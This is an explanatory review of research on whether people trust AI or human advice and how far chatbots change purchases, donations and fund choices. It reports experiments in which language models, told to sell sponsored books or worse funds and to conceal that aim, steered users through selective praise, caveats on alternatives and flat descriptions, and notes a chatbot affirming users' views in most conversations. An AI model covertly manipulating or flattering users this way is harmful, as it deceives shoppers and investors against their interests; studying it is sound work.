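Dietvorst and colleagues had people choose between a person and an algorithm for the whole task, while Logg and colleagues mostly measured how far people moved their own estimates towards advice. Suppose Karl trusts his own judgement slightly more than a model's. If he has to choose one, he chooses himself and appears to reject algorithms. In a judge-advisor experiment, where he can revise his answer after seeing the model's, he might move 40% of the way towards it. Dietvorst and colleagues found that most people who were equally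 confident in the model and the human chose the human, so an all-or-nothing choice can make people appear to reject algorithms even when they are equally confident in both.

The other difference is whether people had seen the algorithm make mistakes. Logg and colleagues point out that in the 2015 studies, people who had not yet seen any forecasts either preferred the model or were indifferent. The finding was about how people react after seeing an algorithm err, but other researchers later cited it as evidence that people distrust algorithms in general.

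*Algorithm Appreciation Rather than Aversion in Judge-Advisor-Systems* (Darrah, Cheung and colleagues, 2026) reports two preregistered studies that gave all participants identical advice under different labels, along with feedback showing that the algorithm was good but not perfect. The researchers had planned to test whether mixing human and algorithmic advice would reduce aversion to algorithms, but they found no aversion. Participants discounted advice less when they believed an algorithm had helped produce it. This casts doubt on the idea that seeing an algorithm make errors is enough to cause aversion. It does not overturn the 2015 result, because these participants could move partway towards the advice and never had to hand the whole task to the algorithm.

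A shopper who asks a chatbot for advice and then decides is in the position of Logg's participants. A shopper who lets an agent make the purchase is closer to the position of Dietvorst's participants, so aversion to algorithms is more likely to matter for buying agents than for chatbots.

### Matters of taste

The tasks in the experiments so far had correct answers. Even the chart and dating tasks asked participants to predict what other people would like, so their answers could be right or wrong. Many purchases depend on the buyer's own taste, and marketing researchers have found more resistance to algorithms in those cases.

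Castelo, Bos and Lehmann (2019), in *Let the Machine Decide*, summarise six experiments with more than 56,000 participants, many of them Facebook users who saw advertisements. Four of the advertisements offered financial or dating advice from either a human or an algorithm. For financial advice, 1.8% of people clicked on the human version and 1.6% on the algorithmic one. For dating advice, the figures were 2.1% and 0.5%. Castelo and colleagues conclude that people trust algorithms more with objective tasks, which involve measurable facts, than with subjective tasks, which depend on opinion or intuition. But a click shows interest in consulting an adviser and does not show whether the person would follow the advice.

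Castelo and colleagues also changed how objective a task seemed. In another experiment, people could rely on an algorithm to predict the value of a stock index. Reliance was 0.41 when the researchers described share prices as driven by numerical indicators and 0.22 when they described them as driven by feelings. Among people who had also read that algorithms can make art and understand emotions, reliance was nearly the same under both descriptions, at 0.40 and 0.36. According to Boston University's *Task-Dependent Algorithm Aversion* (2020), an advertisement for algorithmic dating advice also drew more clicks when it said that quantifiable data is the best way to choose whom to date.

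Longoni and Cian (2020), in *When Consumers Trust AI Recommendations—or Resist Them*, make a similar distinction between practical and pleasurable qualities, using data from more than 3,000 people. In one of their studies, described by Darden, the University of Virginia's business school, people chose between a property picked by an estate agent and one picked by the agent's algorithm. The algorithm's pick was chosen by 60% of people when the instructions stressed practical value, but by only 24% when they stressed how much fun it would be to live there.

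The belief behind these choices seems to affect even what people taste. Longoni and Cian gave participants one of two identical chocolate cakes and told them that either a human or an AI had selected its ingredients. People who ate the "AI" cake rated it healthier but less tasty.

Telling people to consider only practical value, or only pleasure, probably exaggerates the effect, since most buyers care about both. In another study, closer to ordinary shopping, people imagined buying a winter coat and rated how much various features mattered to them. The more they cared about practical features, such as breathability, the more they preferred help from an AI. But when people wanted a recommendation matched to their unique preferences, they preferred a human, whether they were buying for practical use or for pleasure.

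*The Impact of Humans vs. AI Recommendation on Consumer Reactions* (Mazzù, Andria and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes "search products", which buyers can assess before paying, for instance by reading the specifications, from "experience products", which they can judge only by using them. Across three experiments, people said they were more likely to follow an AI than a human expert on search products, because they saw the AI as more transparent and therefore more credible. For experience products, the source made no difference. When the human was described as a highly experienced and reputable "Super Expert", people preferred the human for experience products and had no preference for search products. The experiments measured stated intentions, not purchases, but they show that people's preference between AI and human advice depends on how expert the human is said to be.

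Studies conflict on how people respond to advice from a human and an AI working together. Longoni and Cian report that when an AI assisted a human instead of replacing one, people responded as well to the recommendation as to one from a human alone. In one example, an AI narrowed a range of chocolate bars and a human chocolatier made the final choice. Mazzù and colleagues found that for search products, people rated a Super Expert working with an AI below either of them alone. One possible reason for the difference is that people expect a human to supply taste that an AI lacks, but see little for either to add when they can check the facts themselves. Neither team tested this explanation.

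The social side of a purchase matters too. Mazzù and colleagues cite research showing that people were less willing to use AI to choose a gift for a close friend than for an acquaintance, partly because they doubted it could match the friend's preferences. They also cite evidence that people feel less judged by a robot than by a person when a service encounter is embarrassing, so shoppers may well prefer advice from a machine when buying something embarrassing.

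### What happens when the studies are pooled

Two meta-analyses published in 2025 combined the results of this research. They converted each result into Cohen's d so that experiments using different scales could be compared. Cohen's d is the difference between two groups' averages divided by the standard deviation, a measure of how widely individuals vary. In the photograph experiment, the weights were 0.45 and 0.30, with a standard deviation of about 0.36, so d is 0.15 / 0.36, or 0.42. Here, a positive d means that people favoured the AI, and a negative d means that they favoured the human.

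Zehnle, Hildebrand and Valenzuela (2025), in *Not all AI is created equal*, pooled 440 results from 76,142 people and found an average d of −0.21. On a seven-point rating scale with a standard deviation of 1.5, that is a preference of about 0.3 points for the human.

Results vary widely around this average. Its confidence interval, which shows how precisely the average is known, runs from −0.29 to −0.14. The prediction interval, which should contain the true effect in a new study 95% of the time, runs from about −1.2 to 0.8, so the next experiment could find strong aversion or strong appreciation. If the true effects follow a bell curve around the average, about one new study in three would favour the AI.

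Some of the variation comes from whether the human adviser is an expert. The average d was −0.27 when studies compared AI with a human expert and 0.01 when the human was not an expert. This helps explain why Logg's participants, whose human advisers were other participants, did not show aversion. The difference also matters for shopping, where the alternative to an AI assistant may be an expert, such as a knowledgeable salesman, or amateurs, such as strangers who write reviews.

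The average also differed by the AI's role, at −0.28 for AI with extensive autonomy and close to zero (−0.05) for AI with limited autonomy. This too suggests that shoppers will resist buying agents more than assistants that only advise.

Whether a task is objective or subjective matters less than Castelo's experiments suggest. Zehnle and colleagues found averages of −0.19 for objective tasks and −0.26 for subjective ones, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

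There is only modest evidence that aversion to algorithms is smaller in more realistic studies. The average effect, where negative values mean aversion, was −0.16 when participants' choices had real consequences and −0.22 when they did not. It was −0.14 when researchers recorded actual behaviour and −0.23 otherwise. Neither difference is statistically significant, and the 21 results from field settings averaged −0.25, slightly more aversion than in the rest. Realistic studies seem to be rare, and they have not clearly shown that aversion is small.

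Qin and colleagues (2025), in *AI Aversion or Appreciation?*, looked for the conditions that separate the two reactions. According to MIT Sloan's *Why people favor AI in certain domains but not others*, they pooled more than 160 studies with over 80,000 participants. Coders rated how capable people think AI is at each task, compared with humans, and how much the task calls for a personal approach. One version of the analysis, which divides the tasks at the median ratings, gives these averages:

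| | Little need for a personal approach | Strong need for a personal approach |
|---|---|---|
| AI seen as more capable | 0.20 | −0.36 |
| AI seen as less capable | −0.70 | −0.40 |

People favoured AI only when they thought it more capable and the task was impersonal, such as predicting a product's sales. They preferred humans for film recommendations, where AI does at least as well but people want something personal. Even for impersonal tasks at which people think AI more capable, the 80% prediction interval runs from −0.26 to 0.66, so some new studies would still find aversion. The size of the averages also depends on how the studies are grouped. An alternative analysis with different cut-offs and without eight outliers gives an average of −0.47 for impersonal tasks at which AI seems less capable, but the only positive average is still for impersonal tasks at which AI seems more capable.

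People prefer the adviser they consider more capable, but they turn down a capable AI when a task feels personal. The second finding comes from comparing different studies, which may differ in other ways, but Longoni and Cian's experiment on unique preferences is consistent with it. Qin and colleagues also rated tasks by how analytical or emotional they were, which is close to Castelo's distinction, but those ratings did not significantly predict when people would favour AI.

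The same purchase can raise both impersonal and personal questions. Nora may prefer the chatbot's answer to a salesman's when she asks how long a headphone battery lasts. When she asks which pair will suit her, the salesman has the advantage unless she comes to believe that the chatbot understands what she likes.

### Older experiments and today's chatbots

Most of this evidence is older than the assistants that people now shop with. The newest articles in Qin and colleagues' list are from 2022, and ChatGPT appeared at the end of that year. Zehnle and colleagues' studies end in 2023. In a typical experiment, participants read a line attributing an estimate or recommendation to "an algorithm". The AI gave no explanation in 427 of Zehnle and colleagues' 440 results, whereas a chatbot can ask shoppers what they want and explain its answer.

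Reactions had already begun to change. Zehnle and colleagues sorted their results by period and by the kind of response that researchers measured:

| Response to AI, compared with a human | Average d, 2015–2019 | Average d, 2020–2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Judgements, such as how competent it is | −0.31 | 0.02 |
| Feelings | −0.60 | −0.17 |
| Behaviour | −0.32 | −0.19 |
| All responses | −0.42 | −0.12 |

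By the later period, people on average rated AI about as competent as humans, but they still felt and acted slightly less favourably towards it. Behaviour matters most for purchases, and the change in behaviour over time is small enough to be due to chance. The trend may also partly reflect a change in what researchers chose to study, since the experiments differed over time.

More recent work is consistent with weaker aversion to algorithms. Antoniou (2025), in *Understanding the Source of Algorithmic Aversion*, ran a preregistered experiment in which people evaluated answers to objective and subjective economic questions, with varying information about whether a human or an algorithm had written them. Participants did not systematically favour the human answers.

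The average of −0.21 therefore probably overstates how much people resist a current chatbot that only gives advice. The conditions that Qin and colleagues identify may hold for longer than the effect size, because they concern what people believe about an adviser. But the coders' ratings describe beliefs about earlier AI. If shoppers now think a chatbot understands their tastes, they could welcome its film recommendations instead of resisting them. Researchers would have to repeat the older experiments with current assistants to test this.

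Studies that identify the adviser only with a one-line label also leave out conversation, which may influence a buyer more than the adviser's identity does. Studies of live chats with human and AI advisers test this more directly, as do experiments that tell customers they are talking to a machine.

Finally, comparing advice labeled as human with advice labeled as algorithmic assumes that both are available. At eleven at night, the chatbot may be the only adviser Nora has. Its advice can then change what she buys even if she would have trusted a salesman more.

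## How far can a chatbot change what people buy?

Unlike a label that tells people who is advising them, a chatbot can ask questions, make a case and answer objections. The first of the two e-book experiments by Salvi and colleagues is the clearest test of what this adds. In January 2026, each of 1,209 American readers picked a book from an online catalogue using a search engine, a chatbot that only answered requests, or a chatbot instructed to sell.

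### Search, chat and sales talk

The catalogue held 5,495 Kindle books from two Goodreads lists of the best books of the 2010s and the 2020s, priced between $2.99 and $10. Readers in the search group typed a query, and the software displayed the 50 closest matches on five pages of ten. On each page it chose two books at random as sponsored and moved them to the top, as online shops do with paid placements, but it did not show readers which books were sponsored.

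Everyone else talked to a language model, which turned their requests into searches. Each search returned the five closest matches, one of them randomly chosen as sponsored, and readers swiped through them with the sponsored book first. In the neutral chat group, the researchers told the model to ignore the sponsorship mark, and readers saw the ordinary catalogue descriptions. In the persuasion group, the researchers told the model to convince readers to choose sponsored books, and told it that its efforts "must never be disclosed to participants".

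The researchers randomly assigned each chat to one of five leading models of the time: OpenAI's GPT-5.2, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5, Google's Gemini 3 Pro, and two Chinese models, DeepSeek v3.2 and Qwen3 235b.

| | Search | Neutral chatbot | Persuading chatbot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Readers | 402 | 403 | 404 |
| Chose a sponsored book | 22.4% | 26.8% | 61.2% |
| Kept the book instead of taking $1 | 33.1% | 30.3% | 37.6% |
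| Kept it after learning the purpose of the study | 31.8% | 27.0% | 32.4% |
| Said they noticed bias | 11.7% | 10.7% | 22.3% |
| Detection accuracy | 2.9% | 3.6% | 17.9% |

The two chat groups had the same interface and the same way of finding books, so the 34.4-point gap between them comes from the instructions and what the models did with them. Replacing the search engine with a neutral chatbot raised the sponsored share by only 4.4 points, which could be chance. Measured against search, the persuasion rate was about 6% for the neutral chatbot and 50% for the persuading one.

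Salvi and colleagues planned their groups to be large enough to detect a difference of about 10 points, so their experiment could easily have missed an effect of five points, which would matter to an online shop. The confidence interval for the 4.4-point difference runs from −3.9 to 12.7, so the result does not prove that the chat format is harmless.

No single model accounts for the main result. Among persuading chatbots, the sponsored share ranged from 47.6% for GPT-5.2 to 67.9% for Claude Opus 4.5. With about 80 readers per model, even the difference between these two was not significant after correction for multiple comparisons.

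Two features of the design made the chatbot's job easier than a salesman's. Every book on offer was among the five closest matches to the reader's request, so the sponsored one was seldom unsuitable. The researchers also asked readers not to look the books up elsewhere, whereas a shopper at home can read negative reviews. On the other hand, a real advertiser could choose which shoppers to approach, and Salvi and colleagues think that matching products to people's tastes would make persuasion even stronger.

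### What readers noticed, and what they did once they knew

After the task, readers said whether they had noticed any bias in the recommendations, and those who said yes picked out the books they thought the system had favoured. Detection accuracy, the share of a reader's picks that were sponsored, averaged 17.9% in the persuasion group, counting readers who noticed no bias as zero.

The low figure comes almost entirely from readers who reported no bias. In the persuasion group, 90 people did report bias, and 80.1% of the books they named were sponsored. About 11% of readers in the other two groups also reported bias, although no one had tried to persuade them. Persuasion therefore roughly doubled the share of readers who reported bias.

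If Nora asks for a thriller and the chatbot raves about one of five, she can't tell from that conversation alone whether the book is excellent or someone paid for the praise. She would need to see what the chatbot told other people who made the same request. The models were also told to hide their aim, so the detection figures apply to chatbots that conceal their purpose.

Salvi and colleagues then told readers the purpose of the study and which books were sponsored, and let them choose between the book and the dollar again. They had predicted that nothing would change. In the persuasion group, 26 of the roughly 152 readers who had kept their book, about one in six, now took the dollar. Five others switched from the dollar to the book, so the share keeping the book fell by 5.2 percentage points. It fell by 3.2 points in the neutral chat group and by 1.2 points in the search group, though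 the search group's fall could be chance.

Salvi and colleagues interpret the fall as a reaction against manipulation. The effect is modest, and some of it may come from people feeling they ought to change their answer after hearing that a chatbot misled them. Most readers who had wanted the book still wanted it, which fits with the sponsored books being no worse than the others. The result might not hold for a product that people came to regret.

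### How the models sold books

To find out how the models persuaded, two of the researchers read samples of the conversations and listed eleven tactics, six that make a book sound better and five that make it sound worse. Three language models then checked every book description in 1,207 conversations for each tactic, and the researchers counted a tactic only when all three found it. The conversations came from the persuasion group and from a second study, in which the persuading chatbot either carried sponsorship labels or was instructed to be subtle.

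The table lists the most common tactics. The middle column shows how much more often the models in the persuasion group used a tactic on one kind of book than on the other. The last column shows how much more likely a reader was to choose a sponsored book when the model used the tactic as unevenly as possible than when it treated all the books alike.

| Tactic | Gap in use (points) | Associated change in sponsored choices (points) |
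|---|---|---|
| Lavish praise for sponsored books | 96 | None detectable |
| Linking sponsored books to the reader's own tastes | 65 | +11.8 |
| Unverifiable claims that critics or readers love them | 43 | None detectable |
| Popularity as a reason to choose them | 33 | None detectable |
| Caveats and warnings about the other books | 55 | +20.9 |
| Flat, minimal descriptions of the other books | 42 | +18.9 |

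The two ways of playing down the alternatives were the best predictors of a sponsored choice. The models also wrote about 67 more words on a sponsored book than on an unsponsored one. They rarely made false claims about a book's merits, and those that could be disproved from the catalogue were only 3 points more common for sponsored books.

A headphone seller's assistant could do the same without saying anything untrue. It could describe the $140 pair in a warm paragraph that mentions Nora's train journeys, then say only that the $90 pair is decent, though some people find it tight.

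But these figures are associations, because the researchers did not assign the tactics at random. Each model chose its tactics in response to the reader it was talking to. Suppose a reader asks for a gentle love story, and the sponsored book is the only gentle one of the five. The model can honestly warn her that the other four are grim, but she would probably have picked the gentle one anyway. Salvi and colleagues acknowledge that features of a conversation could have led to both the model's tactic and the reader's choice.

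Praise may still influence choices, but the table can't show whether it does because the models praised nearly every sponsored book, leaving few unpraised ones for comparison. Judging how "flat" a description is was also hard, and the two human coders agreed less on that tactic than on any other. When the researchers added measures of length, confidence and other features of language to the same analysis, all three associations shrank and none remained statistically significant.

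A proper test would instruct one chatbot to praise sponsored books and describe the rest fairly, and another to describe sponsored books plainly and play down the rest. No one has run this test, so the idea that a chatbot sells mainly by making the alternatives sound dull is still a good guess with some support.

### Spending more on a T-shirt

In the e-book study, choosing a more expensive book cost readers nothing. Zac and Gal (2025), in *The price of advice*, instead gave 265 people in a laboratory 15 euros each to buy an item of clothing on Amazon and let them keep whatever they did not spend. One group used ordinary online search. The others used ChatGPT, Gemini, or a customised ChatGPT instructed to steer them towards more expensive items within the budget.

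People who used an assistant spent more than people who searched. The difference was largest with the customised ChatGPT, at more than one euro on average, or about 7% of the budget. The clothes that assistant users bought had no better Amazon ratings than those the search group bought. Zac and Gal conclude that the assistants raised the prices people paid without improving value. The ratings don't fully support this, because buyers take price into account when they judge a product. A 12-euro T-shirt may last longer than a 7-euro one even if both have 4.3 stars.

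The more surprising result is that spending rose with the ordinary ChatGPT and Gemini, which nobody had told to sell anything. Zac and Gal give two reasons. Amazon's own search tends to put best sellers first, while the assistants drew attention to established brands, which often cost more. The language of the conversations also mattered, especially in the customised version, which used slightly warmer and more emotional wording. An assistant told one participant who wanted a black T-shirt that paying a bit more "might save you in the long run". The experiment did not vary brands and wording separately, so it is unclear how much each contributed. Each of the four groups also had only about 66 people.

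Differences in design may explain why the neutral chatbot in the e-book study, by contrast, changed little. It could recommend only from the five books that the software gave it, whereas ChatGPT and Gemini, helping people shop on Amazon, could bring up any brand. Sponsorship in the e-book study was also random, regardless of price or fame, so the sponsored share would not have measured any nudge by the neutral chatbot towards famous authors.

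### An early test with two novels

*Experimental Evidence That Conversational Artificial Intelligence Can Steer Consumer Behavior Without Detection* (Werner, Soraperra and colleagues, January 2024) showed that a chatbot could shift people's choices between products, using a much older model, GPT-4. In the experiment, 528 people in the United Kingdom spent up to ten minutes talking to a shopping assistant about two Haruki Murakami novels, *Norwegian Wood* and *Kafka on the Shore*, then said which one they would want to buy. The researchers picked two books by the same author in the same genre, with similar prices and ratings, so that few people would have a strong preference beforehand.

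The assistant was told to subtly favour one novel and not to lie. When it favoured *Norwegian Wood*, 70% of people chose that book. When it favoured *Kafka on the Shore*, 34% did.

That 36-point gap compares people pushed toward opposite choices, so it is not directly comparable to the 38.8 points from the e-book study. If the two pushes were equally strong, a seller should expect about half that gap from a single push. Without a neutral group, we don't know what people would have chosen otherwise. If 52% would have chosen *Norwegian Wood* after a neutral chat, halfway between the two results, the assistant shifted that share by 18 points in each direction, for a persuasion rate of about 35% to 38%. The choice was also hypothetical, and participants did not receive a novel.

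In one published conversation, the assistant had been instructed to sell *Norwegian Wood*, a realistic novel, to a reader who said they liked fantasy and crime best. Those tastes suited *Kafka on the Shore*, which has talking cats and fish falling from the sky. The assistant conceded the point about fantasy, then recommended *Norwegian Wood* as a refreshing change from the reader's usual genres. The reader replied that it would not be their usual read but that they would be interested in giving it a go.

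About 61% of the participants in that experiment said that the assistant was trying to influence them, compared with 22.3% in the e-book study, but the two figures are not directly comparable. Werner and colleagues told people beforehand that the assistant acted for a seller who preferred to sell some books over others, and made correct answers about its steering eligible for a £2 bonus. Steering is also easier to notice when an assistant spends ten minutes on two books and names one about 1.7 times as often as the other.

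Noticing the steering gave people little protection. The gap between the two directions was about 45 points among those who missed the steering and about 30 points among those who noticed it, a difference that was only marginally significant.

### Better-liked advice, and no change in donations

*People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations* (Maier, Wong and colleagues, 2026) reports a very different result and is a useful check on the other studies. Participants decided how to split a £97 lottery prize between themselves and the Against Malaria Foundation, a charity, and the researchers promised to carry out the winner's decision. A donation is not a purchase, but like most purchases it costs the person money and has no correct answer. Some participants first discussed the decision with ChatGPT-5.5, some with another participant, and some decided alone.

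People rated the AI adviser 0.92 standard deviations more trustworthy than the human one, so a typical person advised by the AI rated their adviser higher than about 82% of the people with a human adviser did. The difference was nearly as large, or larger, for how convincing the advice was, its quality, and how rational the adviser seemed.

Some of that advantage reflects effort. The AI wrote an average of 525 words per conversation, while the human advisers wrote 65. The AI also shared facts about the charity more often and was much more likely to explain its reasoning. The human advisers were untrained strangers, so the study compared the AI with ordinary people, not professional advisers. Among the people who talked to a human adviser, 36% did not believe that it was a person.

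The donations hardly differed, as the averages show:

| Advice | Average donation |
|---|---|
| From ChatGPT-5.5 | £25.80 |
| From another participant | £28.30 |
| None | £30.40 |

None of the differences is statistically significant. Maier and colleagues found that the data comparing AI advice with no advice were only about 2.4 times as likely if there was no difference as if there was one, which they call weak evidence against a difference. By the usual calculation, the data are compatible with AI advice doing anything from lowering the average donation by about £10 to raising it by about £1.

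The experiment would probably have missed some real deference. The AI suggested a specific amount in 64% of conversations, and its suggestions averaged £36.70, about £6 more than people gave unadvised. Even if everyone who heard a specific amount had given exactly that, and everyone else had given the unadvised average, the average donation would have risen by only about £4. A difference between two groups had to be nearly £6 to be statistically significant. If the advice raised some donations and lowered others, those changes would also have offset each other in the average.

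Still, few people seem to have changed their planned donations much. Participants with an adviser stated a provisional donation before the conversation, and that figure accounted for about 69% of the variation in what they finally gave. Stating it may have made people stick to it.

The chatbot gave participants little reason to change their decisions. When the researchers asked the model to make the donation decision itself, it gave the whole £97 to charity all 20 times. But when advising participants, it suggested about £37 on average, close to the human advisers' £35.90. Maier and colleagues think the human advisers resembled the people they advised because both came from the same pool of participants, whereas the model came to resemble them by accommodating their views. The model affirmed what the person was inclined to do in 87% of conversations, compared with 47% for human advisers,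 and never challenged anyone outright. Participants who saw their adviser as more agreeable also saw it as less manipulative.

A chatbot's influence on what people buy doesn't always match how much they like or trust it. Zac and Gal's participants reported less trust in the AI assistants than in ordinary search and found the task harder, but they spent more. In the e-book study, both chat groups rated their experience about 4.2 out of 5, against 3.8 for search, but only the persuading chatbot changed which books people picked. In *The Bots of Persuasion* (2026), people trusted pessimistic-sounding chatbots less but tended to give more to the charity those chatbots promoted, although the effect was small.

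### What explains the difference

The experiments that found large effects differ from the one that found none in the chatbot's goal, the options it could show people, and how firm people's preferences were beforehand.

| Experiment | Goal set by the researchers | Options on offer | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Salvi and colleagues, neutral chatbot | None | Five close matches found by software | 4.4 points above search, possibly chance |
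| Salvi and colleagues, persuading chatbot | Sell sponsored books | Five close matches found by software | 38.8 points above search |
| Zac and Gal, ChatGPT and Gemini | None | Clothes on Amazon | Higher spending than with search |
| Zac and Gal, customised ChatGPT | Sell more expensive clothes | Clothes on Amazon | Over one euro above search |
| Werner and colleagues | Sell one of two novels | Two similar novels | 36 points between opposite goals |
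| Maier and colleagues | None | Any split of £97 | No detectable change |

The evidence is strongest for the effect of the chatbot's goal, because Salvi and colleagues changed the chatbot's instructions while keeping the rest of the shop the same. Maier and colleagues gave their chatbot no goal. Its instructions described the donation decision and asked it to stay on topic.

People's settled views about giving may not explain the null result, because chatbots that were given a goal have changed charitable and political behaviour in other studies. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026), an AI instructed to persuade outperformed professional canvassers at winning real-money donations as well as at changing opinions. In *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (2026), a persuasive AI conversation made people 12.8 points more likely to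 sign a real petition. That study also found no correlation between the conversations' effects on attitudes and their effects on behaviour, which may help explain why Maier and colleagues' participants thought so well of their adviser but gave no more.

In *Prosocial Persuasion at Scale*, Caffier, Stavrova and Kleinberg (2026) found that short donation appeals written by GPT-4.5 raised more money than those written by people, but the differences were small and participants had only a ten-cent bonus to give away. In *AI Persuasion and Financial-Decision Making*, Greubel, Guhling and Herweg (2026) found that a chatbot could push people towards the better of two index funds as well as towards the worse one.

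A chatbot without a goal can still change a purchase if it determines what the shopper sees. This is the most likely reason that ordinary ChatGPT and Gemini raised spending on clothes. Maier and colleagues' chatbot could not do this because everyone already knew the options, which ranged from nothing to £97. Nora probably does not know which headphones exist, so if the assistant names four well-known brands and she chooses among them, its answer has changed her purchase, even if it describes all four fairly and agrees with everything she says.

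The evidence on firm preferences is weaker, because none of these experiments varied how firm people's preferences were. Werner and colleagues deliberately avoided firm preferences, and most of the e-book readers would rather have had a dollar than the book they had just chosen. In the donation study, people started with a figure in mind and mostly ended up close to it, but their chatbot was not trying to change it. A direct test would give the same persuading chatbot to shoppers who have already settled on the $90 headphones and to shoppers who know only that they want headphones for the train. The second group would probably be swayed more, and the size of the difference would indicate whether the 61.2% applies to purchases that people care about or mainly to those they would trade for a dollar.

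## Do people follow good advice more than bad advice?

Deference does little harm if people mostly defer to good advice. Shoppers could tell good advice from bad by evaluating each recommendation, for instance by checking the sums behind it, or by looking at how the adviser's earlier advice turned out. Researchers can see whether people do either only when they know which option is better, so the best evidence comes from a choice between two investment funds and from quiz questions with right and wrong answers.

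### Two index funds, one of them always worse

Greubel and colleagues designed a purchase with a correct answer that is hard to see. In April and May 2026, they gave each investor in an online experiment 100 units of experimental money in each of six periods, with 400 units worth £1. The investor first decided how many units, from 15 to 100, to put into an index fund every period, and the rest stayed in an account that paid no interest. The fund followed an invented share index, which had a 70% chance of rising by 30% in each period and otherwise fell by 10%.

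The investor then chose between two versions of the fund. Fund A took 2 units from every purchase and 9% of the final value, while Fund B took 6 units and 3%.

Because both funds follow the same index, a good or bad market multiplies both results by the same number, and only the fees separate them. If an investor puts in x units, what remains after both fees is 0.91 × (x − 2) with fund A and 0.97 × (x − 6) with fund B. The two are equal when x is about 66.7. Below that amount B is a dominated option, and above it A is:

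| Units invested per period | Left after fees, fund A | Left after fees, fund B | Better fund |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 34.58 | 32.98 | A |
| 66 | 58.24 | 58.20 | A |
| 67 | 59.15 | 59.17 | B |
| 100 | 89.18 | 91.18 | B |

One fund is cheaper overall, but the choice looks like a trade-off because each fund has one lower fee. An investor can compare them by converting the purchase fee to a percentage of the amount invested and adding the two percentages. At 40 units, A costs 5% + 9% = 14% and B costs 15% + 3% = 18%.

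Few people seem to have done this. Of the 300 investors who got no advice, 63.7% chose the better fund, but much of that was luck. The share was 87.7% among those who had invested 67 units or more and 28.1% among those who had invested less. These percentages imply that about four in five investors chose fund B, and that most did so whatever amount they had invested. Greubel and colleagues suggest that people may have looked for the lower management fee, which resembles the annual charge on real funds.

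Another 600 investors discussed the choice with a chatbot that ran on GPT-5 mini, a small OpenAI model. The researchers instructed it to promote one of the two funds, chosen at random, and gave it no script. The chatbot had the fees and the amount the investor had put in. When the researchers asked the same model only to find the better fund for 1,000 different amounts, it was right 99% of the time, so it could have given good advice even when told to promote the worse fund.

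When the chatbot promoted the better fund, 87.2% of investors chose it. When it promoted the worse one, only 34.4% chose the better fund. Without advice, 63.7% would have chosen the better fund and 36.3% the worse one. The persuasion rate is the share of investors the chatbot moved to the fund it promoted, out of those who would otherwise have chosen the other fund. It was about 65% when the chatbot promoted the better fund and about 46% when it promoted the worse one.

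Greubel and colleagues ran the same test with other advisers:

| Adviser | Chose the better fund when the adviser promoted it | Chose the better fund when the adviser promoted the worse one | Persuasion rate, good advice | Persuasion rate, bad advice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot, presented neutrally | 87.2% | 34.4% | 65% | 46% |
| Chatbot, presented as the bank's | 90.0% | 35.2% | 72% | 45% |
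| Another participant, on commission | 80.1% | 48.8% | 45% | 23% |
| Professional financial adviser, on commission | 82.2% | 38.4% | 51% | 40% |

Good advice was more persuasive than bad advice from every adviser, so investors had some ability to tell them apart. How well they could do so is uncertain, because all four comparisons use the same 300 unadvised investors. If that group chose unusually well or badly, all four results would shift.

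It was also too small to protect people. If the neutral chatbot had promoted the better fund half the time, about 61% of investors would have ended up with it, slightly fewer than without any advice. By the same calculation, the chatbot would have had to promote the better fund more than about 55% of the time to leave investors better off on average.

That threshold depends heavily on how well people choose by themselves:

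| Investors who talked to the neutral chatbot | Invested 66 units or less | Invested 67 units or more |
|---|---|---|
| Chose the better fund without advice | 28.1% | 87.7% |
| Chose it when the chatbot promoted it | 74.4% | 95.0% |
| Chose it when the chatbot promoted the worse fund | 15.8% | 48.4% |
| How often the chatbot must be right to help | 21% | 84% |

People who had invested less would have gained from a chatbot that was wrong three times out of four, because they were wrong nearly that often themselves. People who had invested more did well without help, so they would have gained only from a chatbot that was right more than five times out of six. Yet a chatbot promoting the worse fund persuaded nearly half of those who would have chosen well. (The last row assumes investors would respond the same way however often the chatbot was right.) The larger investors also scored higher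 on financial literacy, so Greubel and colleagues doubt that literacy alone protects people from biased AI advice.

### The bank's chatbot and the paid adviser

The investors who used the bank's chatbot knew that another participant, playing the bank, would receive a bonus depending on which fund they chose. That participant earned £2.50 if the investor chose the promoted fund. Greubel and colleagues had expected this knowledge to make investors more sceptical, but the bank's chatbot was about as persuasive as the neutral one, whether it promoted the better fund or the worse one. Neither difference was statistically significant, though the data do not rule out that knowing about the bonus kept several investors in a hundred from choosing the worse fund.

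The warning was also incomplete because it disclosed that the bank had an interest but not which fund the bank preferred. Suspicious investors therefore did not know which way to adjust their choice. The obvious response was to ignore the chatbot and work out the fees, but most had not managed this when they had no adviser.

The human advisers were just as biased. Each could earn £2.50 if the investor chose the fund the researchers had assigned the adviser to promote, and the investors knew a bonus was at stake. Ordinary participants acting as advisers persuaded fewer investors than the chatbot, whether they were promoting the better fund or the worse one. Advisers who listed their occupation as financial adviser came closer to matching the chatbot, but only 200 investors talked to them. When the advice was bad, the difference between these advisers and the chatbot could be due to chance.

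Nora listens to the man in the electronics shop because he knows about headphones, but his being human gives her little protection. In these results, a professional adviser with a commission did nearly as much harm as a chatbot, though a seller can put the chatbot in front of every customer.

Greubel and colleagues searched the conversations for the source of the chatbot's advantage. Most investors sent one message, whether to the chatbot or to a human, so more back-and-forth does not explain it. The chatbot did write longer messages, and it discussed fees in 90.8% of conversations, compared with 80.5% for the humans. Discussing fees does not in itself favor good advice in this experiment, since an adviser can promote either fund by truthfully pointing to its lower fee.

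They then had GPT-5 mini rate how persuasive each conversation was, on a scale from 1 to 9, without being told which advisers were human. The chatbot averaged 6.22 and the humans 4.73. Adjusting for these ratings shrank the gap in success between chatbot and humans from 12.2 percentage points to 2.2. This is weak evidence that better arguments explain the gap, because GPT-5 mini had also written the chatbot's messages and may rate its own style more highly.

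Mistakes in this experiment also cost little. With average index movements, choosing the worse fund cost an investor about six pence at 100 units and never more than nine pence, so many investors may not have thought it worth checking. The comparisons between groups still hold because the amounts were the same for everyone, but someone choosing a pension fund has more money at stake and might check the fees before following advice.

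### Learning from an adviser's record

Shoppers who can't tell whether a piece of advice is good may still be able to tell whether the adviser is reliable. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, Cameron Jones and colleagues tested this with quiz questions about physics, probability, logic and general knowledge. One question asked on which day a sourdough starter that doubles in size every day would be half the size it reaches on day 10. The answer is day 9, though day 5 is tempting. People answered 30 questions, each with two options, and got about half right.

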